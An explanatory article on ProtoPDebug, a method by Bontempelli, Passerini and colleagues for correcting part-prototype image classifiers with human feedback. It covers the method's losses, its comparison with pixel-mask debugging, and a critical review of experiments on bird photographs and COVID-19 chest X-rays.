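# ProtoPDebug: how Andrea Passerini and colleagues correct part-prototype networks with human feedback

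## Part-prototype networks and the misleading features they learn

ProtoPDebug is a method for correcting image classifiers that explain their decisions by pointing to parts of training images. Such a classifier might label a photograph as a woodpecker because one region resembles a woodpecker's head from the training set. Sometimes the classifier learns a misleading part, such as a patch of sky behind the bird. With ProtoPDebug, a person marks the misleading parts and can also mark good ones. Further training then steers the network away from the misleading parts and helps it keep the good ones.

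Andrea Bontempelli, Stefano Teso, Katya Tentori, Fausto Giunchiglia and Andrea Passerini, all of the University of Trento in Italy, described the method in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). They presented the paper in 2023 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, which listed it as a "top 25% paper".

Passerini is the last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior member of the team. Passerini is a full professor at Trento and heads the university's Structured Machine Learning Lab, whose research includes interpretable and interactive machine learning. Teso, the second author, leads a separate Trento group on similar subjects, and CIMeC, the university's centre for mind and brain sciences, lists Passerini as one of that group's collaborators. In *Beyond the black box* (2025),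 an interview with the European innovation organisation 28DIGITAL, Passerini argued that more training data can make a model more accurate without making it reliable, and that people and machines should make decisions together to make up for each other's weaknesses.

### From an image to a label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the part-prototype network, or ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. A ProtoPNet computes its answer by comparing an image with remembered examples. Existing tools drew a heat map of the pixels that seemed to matter to a finished classifier, but they used a separate calculation that might not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. A ProtoPNet stores part-prototypes, each a learned vector that stands for a recognisable part of the training images of one class, such as a wing. Training needs only one label per image, so nobody has to outline heads and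 wings by hand.

Classification starts with an ordinary convolutional network, usually one already trained on a large image collection, which turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. For a 224 × 224 pixel bird photograph, Chen and colleagues obtained a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell held a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing one region of the photograph.

The network then compares every cell with every part-prototype. Let q be the vector in one cell and p a part-prototype, which has the same length. The activation, a score for how closely that part of the image matches the part-prototype, depends only on the squared distance between them:

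act(p, q) = log(‖p − q‖² + 1) − log(‖p − q‖² + ε)

The small positive constant ε keeps the score finite when the two vectors coincide. The score falls sharply as the vectors move apart. If ε is 0.0001, the score is about 9.2 for an exact match, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.7 for a squared distance of 1.

Each part-prototype has 49 activations, one per cell, and the network keeps the highest, so a head counts as present wherever it appears in the picture. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a part-prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

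The last step adds up the evidence. If aⱼ(x) is the highest activation of part-prototype j on image x, and wⱼ(y) is the weight that connects it to class y, the score of the class is

s(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ(y) · aⱼ(x)

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head contributed an activation of 6.499 and the wing 4.392, and the correct species had the highest weighted total.

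ProtoPNets were nearly as accurate as the same convolutional networks without the part-prototype layer. On a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with ten part-prototypes per species, their accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower. With two of the six underlying networks, the ProtoPNet was more accurate, scoring 76.1% against 74.6% with VGG-16 and 78.0% against 75.1% with VGG-19.

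### How the network learns its parts

Training runs in three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the convolutional layers and the part-prototypes together. It keeps the final weights fixed at 1 between a part-prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between it and every other class. The training loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong labels. The clustering loss is small when each training image contains at least one part close to some part-prototype of its own class. The separation loss is small when the parts of an image are far from the part-prototypes of all other classes. Together, these terms favour parts that recur in one class and not in others.

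The second stage, projection, replaces each part-prototype with the closest image part from the training images of its class. Before this, a part-prototype is a point in an abstract space that may not match any real image part, so projection makes it possible to show each one as a piece of a photograph. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the part-prototypes only a little, it cannot change the label of an image that the network had classified correctly by a wide enough margin.

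In the third stage, the algorithm refits the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on absent features, such as the lack of a woodpecker's head, to classify a bird as a sparrow.

A user who asks why the network chose a label gets three things for each part-prototype. The first is a relevance score, the product wⱼ(y) · aⱼ(x) that went into the sum. The second is an attribution map, a heat map of where the part-prototype activates, which the software makes by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of activations to the size of the image. The third is the source image, the training photograph that supplied the part during projection.

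The scores and weights in this explanation are the ones that produced the label, which is an advantage over a heat map computed afterwards. But as Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, a part-prototype that activates on a yellow square may be responding to the shape, the colour or both. The map shows where the match is, but people have to guess what matched. Any method that asks people to judge part-prototypes by sight has this ambiguity.

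### How a confounder becomes a part-prototype

A confounder is a feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define it. Passerini's example in the interview is a classifier that learns to recognise wolves by the snow around them, and then labels a dog in the snow as a wolf. Text on chest X-rays can similarly be a confounder for a COVID-19 classifier.

In an example from Bontempelli and colleagues, every training photograph of the Crested Auklet, a small seabird, contains a blue square, and no other photograph does. The square is then a nearly ideal part-prototype as measured by the training losses. The clustering loss is low because the square looks much the same in every auklet picture, whereas the bird's head changes with pose and light. The separation loss and the penalty for wrong labels are also low because the square appears in no other class. Projection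 doesn't correct the prototype, because it replaces it with the closest real image part, which also shows the blue square.

On new images, the network may fail to recognize an auklet if the image has no square, because it relies on that feature. It also labels birds of other species as auklets when their images contain a square, as happens to a Laysan albatross in the paper's illustration. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the square always indicates the correct class in the training set, but the explanation does, because the part-prototype's source image shows a blue square and no bird.

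Chen and colleagues had already noticed that some part-prototypes represented background, and they automatically pruned any whose closest training parts came from a mixture of classes. This rule removes prototypes of foliage that appears behind many species, but it would keep the blue square, since the square's closest matches all come from auklets. The more closely a confounder is tied to one class, the harder it is for a statistical rule of this kind to distinguish it from a real feature, and someone who knows what an auklet looks like then has to identify it.

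Bontempelli and colleagues found that, in tasks with confounders, projection tended to pull part-prototypes closer to the confounder. They switched it off in their experiments because leaving it on would have biased the comparison against the plain ProtoPNet. They say little about the drawback of this choice. Without projection, a part-prototype need not match any real image part, and elsewhere they cite projection as the reason people can understand what a part-prototype stands for. A user can still inspect the images on which a part-prototype activates most strongly.

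### Correcting a network with pixel masks

Before ProtoPDebug, the usual way to pass human knowledge of this kind to a network was the pixel mask, an annotation of which pixels in one image are relevant to its label. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set the pattern. They measured how much a classifier depended on each pixel by its input gradient, that is, by how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

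λ · Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

Here Aₙ_d is 1 if the annotator has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Large gradients on irrelevant pixels raise the penalty, while gradients on relevant pixels do not affect it. Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients on relevant pixels because even a good classifier should have small gradients far from the boundary between two classes.

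Their test resembles the blue square. They put a small grey patch in a random corner of each image in a collection of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A plain network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without patches. When masks covered the patches in all the training images, test accuracy returned to 96%.

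Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, brought the idea to ProtoPNets. They wanted to classify the margins of breast lesions in mammograms, and a plain ProtoPNet did well on validation images while relying on regions with no medical bearing on the answer. So a radiologist marked the parts of the lesion's edge that mattered, and the authors added a loss that uses these marks. In the notation of Bontempelli and colleagues, each annotated image x contributes

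Σ ‖(1 − m) ⊙ attr(p, x)‖ over the part-prototypes p of the image's own class, plus

Σ ‖attr(p, x)‖ over the part-prototypes p of all other classes.

The mask m is 1 on relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, attr(p, x) is the attribution map, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The first sum penalises a part-prototype of the correct class for activating outside the marked region. The second penalises part-prototypes of the wrong classes for activating anywhere, which reinforces the separation loss.

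Barnett and colleagues measured the effect by activation precision, the share of a part-prototype's strongest activation that falls on the relevant object. When the relevant object was the whole lesion, precision was 0.94 for IAIA-BL and 0.51 for the plain ProtoPNet. When it was only the area the radiologist had marked more finely, precision was 0.41 and 0.24. IAIA-BL also averages the top 5% of activations, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the highest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the masks. The test set had only 78 images, but a rise from 0.51 to 0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance. IAIA-BL was the only existing debugger for ProtoPNets when Bontempelli and colleagues wrote their paper, and they compare their own debugger with it.

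They object to it because a mask only records positions in one photograph. The upper left corner may be background in one auklet picture and contain the bird's head in the next, so the first mask is no guide to the second. A mask also doesn't identify what is wrong with the pixels it excludes, since the blue square and the harmless rock beside it both get a zero. An annotator who sees immediately that the square is the problem must still go through the images one by one.

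The number of masks needed depends on the task. In a toy problem from Ross and colleagues, where the feature to be avoided was always in the four corners, switching the network to another rule took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every training step included some annotated images, 50 were enough. Barnett and colleagues designed their method for scarce annotations because radiologists' time is expensive. They used fine marks on just 30 images, although they also had rectangles around every lesion. A penalty on one image changes a part-prototype that the network applies to all images, so some of the correction carries over. But the corners in the first task were fixed, and in the second a radiologist had already cropped the region containing the lesion. A confounder that appears in different places in uncropped photographs is harder to correct with masks.

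### A catalogue of bugs, without experiments

Four of the five authors, all but Tentori, had set out the alternative in their 2021 framework paper. It covers concept-based models, a family of classifiers that includes ProtoPNets. These models first detect a set of concepts and then combine them into a decision. Either the concepts or the weights that combine them can be wrong, and the two faults need different repairs. The four researchers propose that a person first check whether the model has enough good concepts to reach the right label. If it does, correcting the weights is enough; otherwise, the concepts need work.

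The paper also explains why forbidding one offending part-prototype is not enough. Suppose half the images in a class contain a green circle, the other half contain a pink triangle, and all of them happen to contain a yellow square. A ProtoPNet with two part-prototypes for this class learns the square as the first. If the trainer penalises the first part-prototype for this, the network can learn the square again as the second and classify the training set as well as before. The same can happen if the trainer deletes the first part-prototype and trains the rest.

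The authors proposed storing the rejected concepts themselves. Their loss compares each current concept with the stored ones and penalises any weight on a concept that resembles them, whatever its number. Feedback in this form can also apply to more than one image. A person could rule out snow for the class "wolf" but leave it available for "winter", or rule out a scanner artefact for every class at once.

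Passerini and colleagues only proposed all of this in 2021. Their paper contains no experiments, and they wrote that empirical validation was under way. When they built ProtoPDebug, they kept the memory of rejected concepts but moved the penalty from the weights to the part-prototypes.

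## How ProtoPDebug turns human judgments into a corrected network

### Why deleting a bad part-prototype is not enough

A trainer can delete a part-prototype that shows a blue square and retrain the remaining ones, but one of them may learn the square again, as in the yellow-square example from 2021. The trainer can instead freeze the remaining part-prototypes and refit only the final weights. This prevents relearning, but the network then has to classify images using only what those part-prototypes have already learned.

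That may be very little, as Bontempelli and colleagues illustrated with two small demonstrations. They added a coloured square to the training photographs of three out of five bird species, then trained ProtoPNets with two part-prototypes per species. In one network, both part-prototypes of a species had learned the square. This can easily happen because the ProtoPNet loss has no term that makes the part-prototypes of a class differ from each other. Deleting both would leave the species with no part-prototypes.

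For the other demonstration, they added a term meant to keep the part-prototypes of a class apart, with a weight of 0.1. (The printed formula needs a minus sign to have this effect.) One part-prototype then activated on the square, and the other activated on a region that was neither interpretable nor useful for telling the birds apart. Training does little to improve the second part-prototype once the square identifies a species perfectly in the training set, because a better one would hardly lower the training loss. The evidence in each case consists of attribution maps for one species. The authors did not report the networks' accuracy after deletion.

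Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, measured the effect of deletion. Six people removed concepts that they considered misleading from two kinds of concept-based classifier. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually indicates the answer. The researchers reported accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. For PIP-Net, a later variant of ProtoPNet that learned roughly 100 to 200 concepts, deletion raised this accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%. Further training on the same biased photographs left it at 72.5%. These differences are about as large as the variation between sessions, so neither step helped much.

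The other classifier used only about 10 to 30 concepts, each described in words. Deleting concepts cut its worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% on average, although results varied widely between sessions. Ordinary retraining raised that accuracy to 33.2%, but the classifier then relied on new background concepts such as water and bamboo.

Deleting part-prototypes does less harm when a network has enough good ones left. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 part-prototypes on 200 bird species, without planting a confounder. On average, 206 of the part-prototypes did not overlap with the bird. Disabling these lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 77.0%, and refitting the final weights raised it to 77.6%, not significantly different from the original accuracy. The case against deletion is therefore strongest when a confounder dominates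 a class that has few part-prototypes, as in the demonstrations by Bontempelli and colleagues.

### A round of debugging

ProtoPDebug starts with a trained ProtoPNet, its training images and two empty collections, one for forbidden concepts and one for valid ones. For each part-prototype, it finds the training images that activate the part-prototype most strongly, including the part-prototype's source image, and shows a person an attribution map for each image. Bontempelli and colleagues used five images per part-prototype for birds and ten for chest X-rays.

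The person judges each activation separately, because the same part-prototype may respond to a wing in one photograph and to the sky in another. In the code that Bontempelli and colleagues released, the person types "y" if the highlighted patch covers only or almost only background. They type "r" to mark a patch on the bird as worth remembering, and "n" to skip a patch that is neither clearly bad nor especially good, without storing anything.

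A rejected activation becomes a cut-out, the box that contains 95% of the part-prototype's activation on that image, or several boxes if the activation falls in separate places. The released code does not fully automate this step. According to its instructions, the user must extract the patches from the selected images by hand. Each judgment therefore takes somewhat more work than a keystroke, but less than outlining the relevant pixels in every photograph.

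The convolutional layers then turn the cut-out into a vector of the same kind as a part-prototype, so that the activation formula can compare the two. The software stores this vector in a list of forbidden concepts. Each class has its own list, and the person decides whether to add the concept to one list or all. Cut-outs that the person marks as good go through the same steps and become valid concepts.

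After the person has inspected all the part-prototypes, the software retrains the network, starting from the previous round's model. The person then inspects the new part-prototypes in the same way, and the process ends when they find no more confounders.

Several rounds may be necessary because a part-prototype that moves away from one confounder can settle on another. Gerstenberger and colleagues observed this with a similar procedure, in which a program replaced the user and relied on outlines of the birds. After the first round, between 38 and 77 of the 2,000 part-prototypes still did not overlap a bird, but none of them showed the same image patch as before. After five rounds, all of the part-prototypes overlapped a bird.

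The stopping rule depends on which images the person sees. A part-prototype might respond to birds in the five images that activate it most and to branches in images that activate it less. A person who sees only the top five would find no confounder, even though the branches could still affect how the network classifies other images.

### The forgetting and remembering losses

Retraining uses the ordinary ProtoPNet loss with two additions. Let K be the number of classes, P(y) the part-prototypes of class y, F(y) its forbidden concepts and V(y) its valid concepts. The forgetting loss is

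L_forget = (1/K) Σ_y max act(p, f), over all p in P(y) and f in F(y).

For each class, the formula compares every part-prototype with every forbidden concept and keeps the highest activation, which belongs to the closest pair. It then averages these values over the classes. Minimising the loss pushes the closest pair in each class apart. If both part-prototypes of a class show the blue square, training first pushes away the one that matches it better, until the other becomes the closest, and then pushes that one away too.

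Because of the maximum, the forgetting loss penalizes whichever part-prototype drifts back towards the square and becomes the closest match. The ordinary loss, not the forgetting loss, guides what the part-prototypes learn instead. It rises when the network can no longer use the square to get the labels right.

Penalising a part-prototype's final-layer weight, as in the 2021 proposal, could stop it from affecting the prediction but leave it representing the square. The forgetting loss moves the part-prototype itself away from the square so it can represent something else, which matters when a class has only two part-prototypes.

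The remembering loss has the same form, but with a minimum and a minus sign:

L_remember = −(1/K) Σ_y min act(p, v), over all p in P(y) and v in V(y).

Here the formula picks out the weakest match between any part-prototype of the class and any of that class's valid concepts. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by strengthening this match. With a single valid concept, the loss pulls all the part-prototypes of the class towards it.

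With several valid concepts, the formula can favor part-prototypes that represent none of them. Suppose a person marks a head and a wing as valid for a species with two part-prototypes. Ideally, each part would get its own part-prototype, but the remembering loss would then penalize the head part-prototype for matching the wing poorly. Taken alone, this loss is lowest when both part-prototypes lie halfway between the head and the wing, where they may represent neither. Using only the best-matching part-prototype for each valid concept would avoid this problem.

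In practice, the other losses limit the effect. Bontempelli and colleagues set the weight of the remembering loss to zero for birds and to 0.01 late in the X-ray experiment, where it still appeared to help.

The full training objective is

L = L_ProtoPNet + λ_f · L_forget + λ_r · L_remember,

where λ_f and λ_r are the weights of the two new terms. The authors arrive at it from a stricter goal, which is to find new parameters θ′ that stay as close as possible to the old parameters θ while the network activates little or not at all on the forbidden concepts. They measure closeness by

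d(θ, θ′)² = ‖φ − φ′‖² + min_π Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − p′_π(j)‖² + ‖w − w′‖².

φ denotes the parameters of the convolutional layers, and w denotes the final weights. The order of the part-prototypes has no meaning, so π pairs each old one with a new one in the way that minimizes the total distance.

Strictly banning activation on forbidden concepts would make the optimisation difficult, so Passerini and colleagues use a penalty instead, which gives the objective d² + λ · L_forget. Their final training objective omits d². The remembering loss partly replaces it, since a high activation means a short distance, but this loss protects only the concepts that a person has marked as valid.

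In the bird experiments, the remembering loss had a weight of zero, so no term in the objective measured how far the network had moved from its earlier state. But retraining started from the previous round's model, and the authors froze the pre-trained convolutional layers. Freezing them also helps the forgetting loss move the part-prototype away from the cut-out. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by changing the cut-out's vector instead.

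### How strong the penalty is

The penalty depends on the constant ε in the activation formula, which Bontempelli and colleagues set to 10⁻⁸ for the forgetting loss. Suppose there are five classes, only one has a forbidden concept, and λ_f is 100, as in the bird experiments. The other four classes add nothing, so the weighted penalty is 100 × act / 5, or 20 times the highest activation.

| Squared distance to the forbidden concept | Activation | Weighted penalty |
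|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 1.9 |

For comparison, a network that guesses at random among five classes has a label penalty of about 1.6 per image. A close match with a forbidden concept therefore adds a far larger penalty than the network could avoid by using the confounder to get its labels right. The gradient that pushes the part-prototype away also weakens quickly with distance. It is about 20 times as large at a squared distance of 0.01 as at 1.

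The penalty never reaches zero, and it doesn't set a minimum distance for the part-prototype. Training stops where the loss terms balance. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to corrections that rely on retraining and offer a method that can guarantee removal.

A confounder may also survive because the forgetting loss measures the distance to the stored cut-out, whereas classification depends on the distance to parts of new images. The convolutional layers may give a blue square on rock a rather different vector from a blue square on water. A part-prototype could then move away from the stored square and still respond to others. One cut-out can replace many pixel masks only if the network represents the confounder's different appearances similarly. If it doesn't, the person has to reject more examples in later rounds.

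### From images to concepts

The forgetting loss closely resembles the separation loss that ProtoPNets already use. For N training images, the separation loss is

L_sep = −(1/N) Σ_(x,y) min ‖p − q‖²,

where the minimum runs over the parts q of image x and the part-prototypes p of all classes other than its own class y. Bontempelli and colleagues describe the forgetting loss as a "lifted" version, because it sums over classes and stored concepts where the separation loss sums over individual images. The minimum becomes a maximum because activation rises as distance falls, so both formulas select the closest pair.

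The separation loss cannot remove the blue square, because the square appears only in photographs of auklets. A person provides the missing counterexample by forbidding a cut-out of the square, which in effect tells the network to treat the square as belonging to another class.

The separation loss decreases by the same amount with each additional unit of squared distance, while the forgetting loss decreases mostly when the part-prototype is still close to the forbidden concept. Once the part-prototype is well clear of that concept, the other loss terms largely determine where it goes.

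The authors also compare the remembering loss to the clustering loss, but this parallel is looser. The clustering loss is small if each image has one close match, whereas the remembering loss is small only if all the part-prototypes of a class match all its valid concepts. A direct copy of the clustering loss would reward only the best match, so it would not pull the head and wing part-prototypes together.

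### Risks that the authors name

Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that debugging becomes difficult if people can't understand the network's concepts. Their answer to this problem relies on projection, which they switched off in their own experiments. They also suggest using extra labels and suitable training penalties to guide the network towards desirable concepts.

In the 2021 framework, Bontempelli and colleagues considered concepts that look like random blobs but still separate the classes. They argued that if people cannot tell what a concept represents, they cannot explain how to improve it, so the only option is to train the model to avoid it. ProtoPDebug allows this, since a person can reject any cut-out. But a patch that looks meaningless to a layperson may contain something an expert would recognise, and rejecting it could remove a useful feature.

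Explanations can also reveal private information, because the annotator sees real training images, which in a medical task could be patients' scans. An annotator could also corrupt the network on purpose by forbidding real features or marking confounders as valid. To reduce both risks, Bontempelli and colleagues recommend giving only trusted, authorised annotators access to the model and its explanations.

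Restricting access is a reasonable precaution during debugging, but a finished ProtoPNet still explains its decisions by showing parts of training images, so its later users may see private material too. Restricting access also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The forgetting loss responds to the closest forbidden concept, however many other judgments are correct, so accidentally forbidding a single bird's head can push part-prototypes away from a feature the network needs.

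## What the authors' experiments found

Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on three problems. They added coloured squares to bird photographs, asked members of the public to spot natural backgrounds behind birds, and tried the method on chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19.

### How the authors measured success

Most of the results are F1 scores. For a single class, F1 combines precision, the share of the images with that label that really belong to the class, and recall, the share of the class's images that get the label:

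F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 30 Cliff Swallows, and a network labels 40 images as Cliff Swallows, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.69. Macro F1 is the plain average of every class's F1 score, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The other score is activation precision, which Barnett and colleagues had used to check whether IAIA-BL's part-prototypes activated on the lesion. For each image, the software keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the attribution map. Let aᵢ be the activation at pixel i, let tᵢ be 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest, and let mᵢ be 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The score for the image is

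Σᵢ mᵢ tᵢ aᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ aᵢ

and the software averages it over all the images. Barnett and colleagues counted every pixel in the top 5% equally. Bontempelli and colleagues weight each pixel by its activation, because they thought the original too harsh on corrections that move most of the activation, but not all of it, onto the object. If six of the top pixels lie on the bird with an activation of 2, and four lie off it with an activation of 1, the original score is 0.6 and the weighted one is 0.75. The weighted scores are therefore not comparable with those for IAIA-BL on mammograms. A high score also doesn't mean that the part-prototype has found a feature that distinguishes one species from another. It only has to activate on the bird.

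### Settings that the experiments share

Each class had two part-prototypes, whereas Chen and colleagues had used ten per class. The authors report that adding more brought no benefit. With so few, a person can inspect the whole network in minutes.

The pre-trained convolutional layers stayed frozen, so the experiments show what ProtoPDebug can do when the features already distinguish the bird from the confounder. They don't show whether it works when the features would have to change.

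The authors also left projection off throughout. Getting an ordinary ProtoPNet, with every part-prototype tied to a real image part, would require switching it back on after debugging. That might pull some part-prototypes back towards a confounder, but the authors did not test this.

One training run took 5 to 30 minutes on a machine with two graphics cards, so a person could work through several rounds in a day.

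### Coloured squares

For the controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues took five species from the standard collection of bird photographs: three albatrosses, the Groove-billed Ani and the Crested Auklet. They added a coloured square at a random position to the training photographs of the auklet and two of the albatrosses. The squares were all the same size, but each species had its own colour. None of the 132 test photographs contained a square. There were only 30 training photographs per species, so the authors rotated, skewed and sheared them to make 900.

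ProtoPDebug received one cut-out per square, three in all, before training began. Nobody inspected the network during training, so this experiment tests only the forgetting loss, not the full debugging loop. The authors compared ProtoPDebug with a plain ProtoPNet, with a ProtoPNet trained on the same photographs without squares, and with IAIA-BL, the earlier method based on pixel masks. IAIA-BL received masks for three images, or for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training set. After the rotations and distortions, 5% would be 225 images.

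Every network reached an almost perfect F1 on the training photographs within 15 passes through the data. On the test photographs, the plain ProtoPNet did much worse than the one trained on clean photographs, without the squares. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than the plain ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with masks for every image it fell short of the network trained on clean photographs. ProtoPDebug, with its three cut-outs, matched the network trained on clean photographs. These results are averages over 15 runs according to the text, or 17 according to the graph's caption. The paper shows them as curves and doesn't state the size of the gaps.

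The authors chose the weight of the IAIA-BL penalty by comparing F1 on the test photographs. Tuning on test data usually inflates a method's score, so this should have helped IAIA-BL. But they tried only four values (0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100), with three runs each, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller weight might have done better. They describe the results for different weights as inconsistent. They don't explain how they chose the weight of 100 for their own forgetting loss.

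IAIA-BL's failure with a full set of masks is odd, because those masks show where the square is in every training image. The more likely cause is its loss, or the weight of that loss, rather than a lack of information. Ross and colleagues had restored full accuracy with masks in a similar test with grey patches, although they used a different kind of network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ProtoPDebug needs very little feedback, but weaker evidence that pixel masks cannot correct the network.

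A coloured square is also about the easiest confounder to forbid with a single cut-out, because it looks the same in every photograph. ProtoPDebug occasionally relied on the water behind the birds instead, which was not a forbidden concept.

### Natural backgrounds and lay judges

The next experiment dealt with backgrounds such as water, sky and branches. To find species with strongly misleading backgrounds, Bontempelli and colleagues edited the test photographs so that birds of one species appeared against the background of another. They trained one ProtoPNet on birds without backgrounds and another on whole photographs, then picked the 20 of 200 species for which the two networks' F1 scores on the edited photographs differed most. They repeated the procedure within those 20 to pick the five with the largest difference. The network learned all 20 species, but people gave feedback on only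 these five.

The authors recruited the judges through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All were laypeople and native English speakers, and each round used ten new judges. For every part-prototype, the software took the five training images that activated it most and highlighted the pixels in the top 5% of activation. It dropped patches smaller than 200 pixels, which people might have missed. The judges decided whether each remaining patch covered some part of the bird or only, or almost only, background. If at least 80% chose background, the patch became a forbidden concept.

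Participants took six seconds per judgment on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time. In addition to an hourly fee, the authors offered a bonus to anyone whose answers on five randomly chosen images matched those of at least 80% of the others. Such a bonus rewards care, but it also rewards guessing what other people will say. It probably made little difference with a question this easy. However, the question was easy because it left out detail. A patch that covers a wingtip and a large piece of sky counts as bird, and nobody was asked whether the part was typical of the species.

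| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | No 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

The share of background patches fell from 20% to 4%. In the first round, the network relied on branches for two of the species and on the sky for another. After the first correction it mostly avoided these, but it picked up new confounders, such as the sea behind the Black-footed Albatross. Based on the participants' verdicts, the procedure ended after the third round, even though three background patches remained. The authors accepted a part-prototype once its most activated image was free of confounders, which is a looser rule than stopping only when people find no confounders.

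At six seconds each, the 249 patches would take one person about 25 minutes, or about four hours in total for the ten people in each round. A larger ProtoPNet, with 200 species and ten part-prototypes for each, would produce 10,000 images to inspect per round. Even with only one patch per image, one person would need nearly 17 hours to inspect them.

The corrected network was better on all five species by F1:

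| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed Albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green Violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside Sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff Swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |

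Mean F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, with the flycatcher and the violetear, a hummingbird, accounting for about four-fifths of the gain. Both started with a part-prototype that activated largely off the bird. The Seaside Sparrow's part-prototypes moved further onto the bird, from 0.79 to 0.95, but its F1 hardly changed, so removing the background from an explanation doesn't guarantee that the network has found better features for classifying the bird.

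The authors report that mean activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90. However, 0.68 is the mean for only one of each species' two part-prototypes. The mean over both is 0.72, so the gain is 0.18 rather than 0.22, which is still large. The data preparation that Bontempelli and colleagues describe with their code crops each photograph to a box around the bird. This leaves less background, so more of any activation will fall on the bird by chance, which may explain why the starting precision looks high for a network that relies on backgrounds.

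In every species, the activation precision of the two corrected part-prototypes differs by at most 0.01. Both may have learned the same part of the bird. Nothing in the training objective prevents this, and three of the five species already had near-equal pairs before any correction. Equal averages don't prove that the pairs are duplicates, but if they are, the network explains each species by a single feature.

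The authors say they picked the five most confounded species to show how much improvement was possible, so a typical species would presumably gain less than the averages suggest. They give no scores for the other 15 species in the network, so the table wouldn't show whether a correction that helped the violetear made the network worse at recognising one of them. The paper doesn't specify whether the final F1 scores come from the ordinary test photographs or from the ones with exchanged backgrounds, where relying on the background lowers performance far more.

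This experiment also leaves out IAIA-BL, so the claim that ProtoPDebug outperforms it rests on the experiment with coloured squares. It also lacks a control that trained for equally long without feedback. The "before" column describes the network after its first round of training, while the corrected network had two more rounds, and a control would have shown how much of the gain in F1 came from the extra training. Longer training on the same photographs is less likely to explain the change in activation precision, because the backgrounds remained just as useful for getting the training labels right.

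### Chest X-rays

The authors used COVID-19 as a case in which other researchers had already found the confounders. Early in the pandemic, several groups published classifiers that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The university's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), reported that accuracy fell by half. Heat maps of the pixels that mattered to the predictions showed that the networks often relied on text markers, image corners or the patient's position, as well as or instead of the lungs.

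The cause was how researchers had assembled the data. When all the positive images come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, a network can learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease. Janizek called this worst-case confounding, and told the Allen School that techniques for weakening milder associations do not work when the association is perfect.

The training data of Bontempelli and colleagues come close to this. They used 250 COVID-positive and 7,390 negative X-rays from two public collections, GitHub-COVID and ChestX-ray14. ChestX-ray14 dates from 2017, before COVID-19 existed, so every positive image must have come from GitHub-COVID. They tested on 1,744 images from two other collections, where shortcuts learned from the training data should fail. DeGrave and colleagues' networks had to recognise COVID-19 among 14 other conditions, but Bontempelli and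 colleagues simplified the task to separating COVID-19 X-rays from those with no disease.

Members of the lab gave the feedback themselves. They justified this by the high agreement among participants in the bird experiment. This is not a strong argument, because reading an X-ray requires training and seeing whether a patch covers a bird does not. They kept to confounders that anyone could recognise, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. The authors note that a medical expert could also show the network which parts of the lungs matter.

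The authors took forbidden cut-outs only from images that activated the part-prototype, since it could not affect the label of other images. They took valid cut-outs even where the activation was zero, so that the remembering loss could raise it. One of the two part-prototypes in each class never activated, so the network had only one working part-prototype for COVID-19 and one for its absence.

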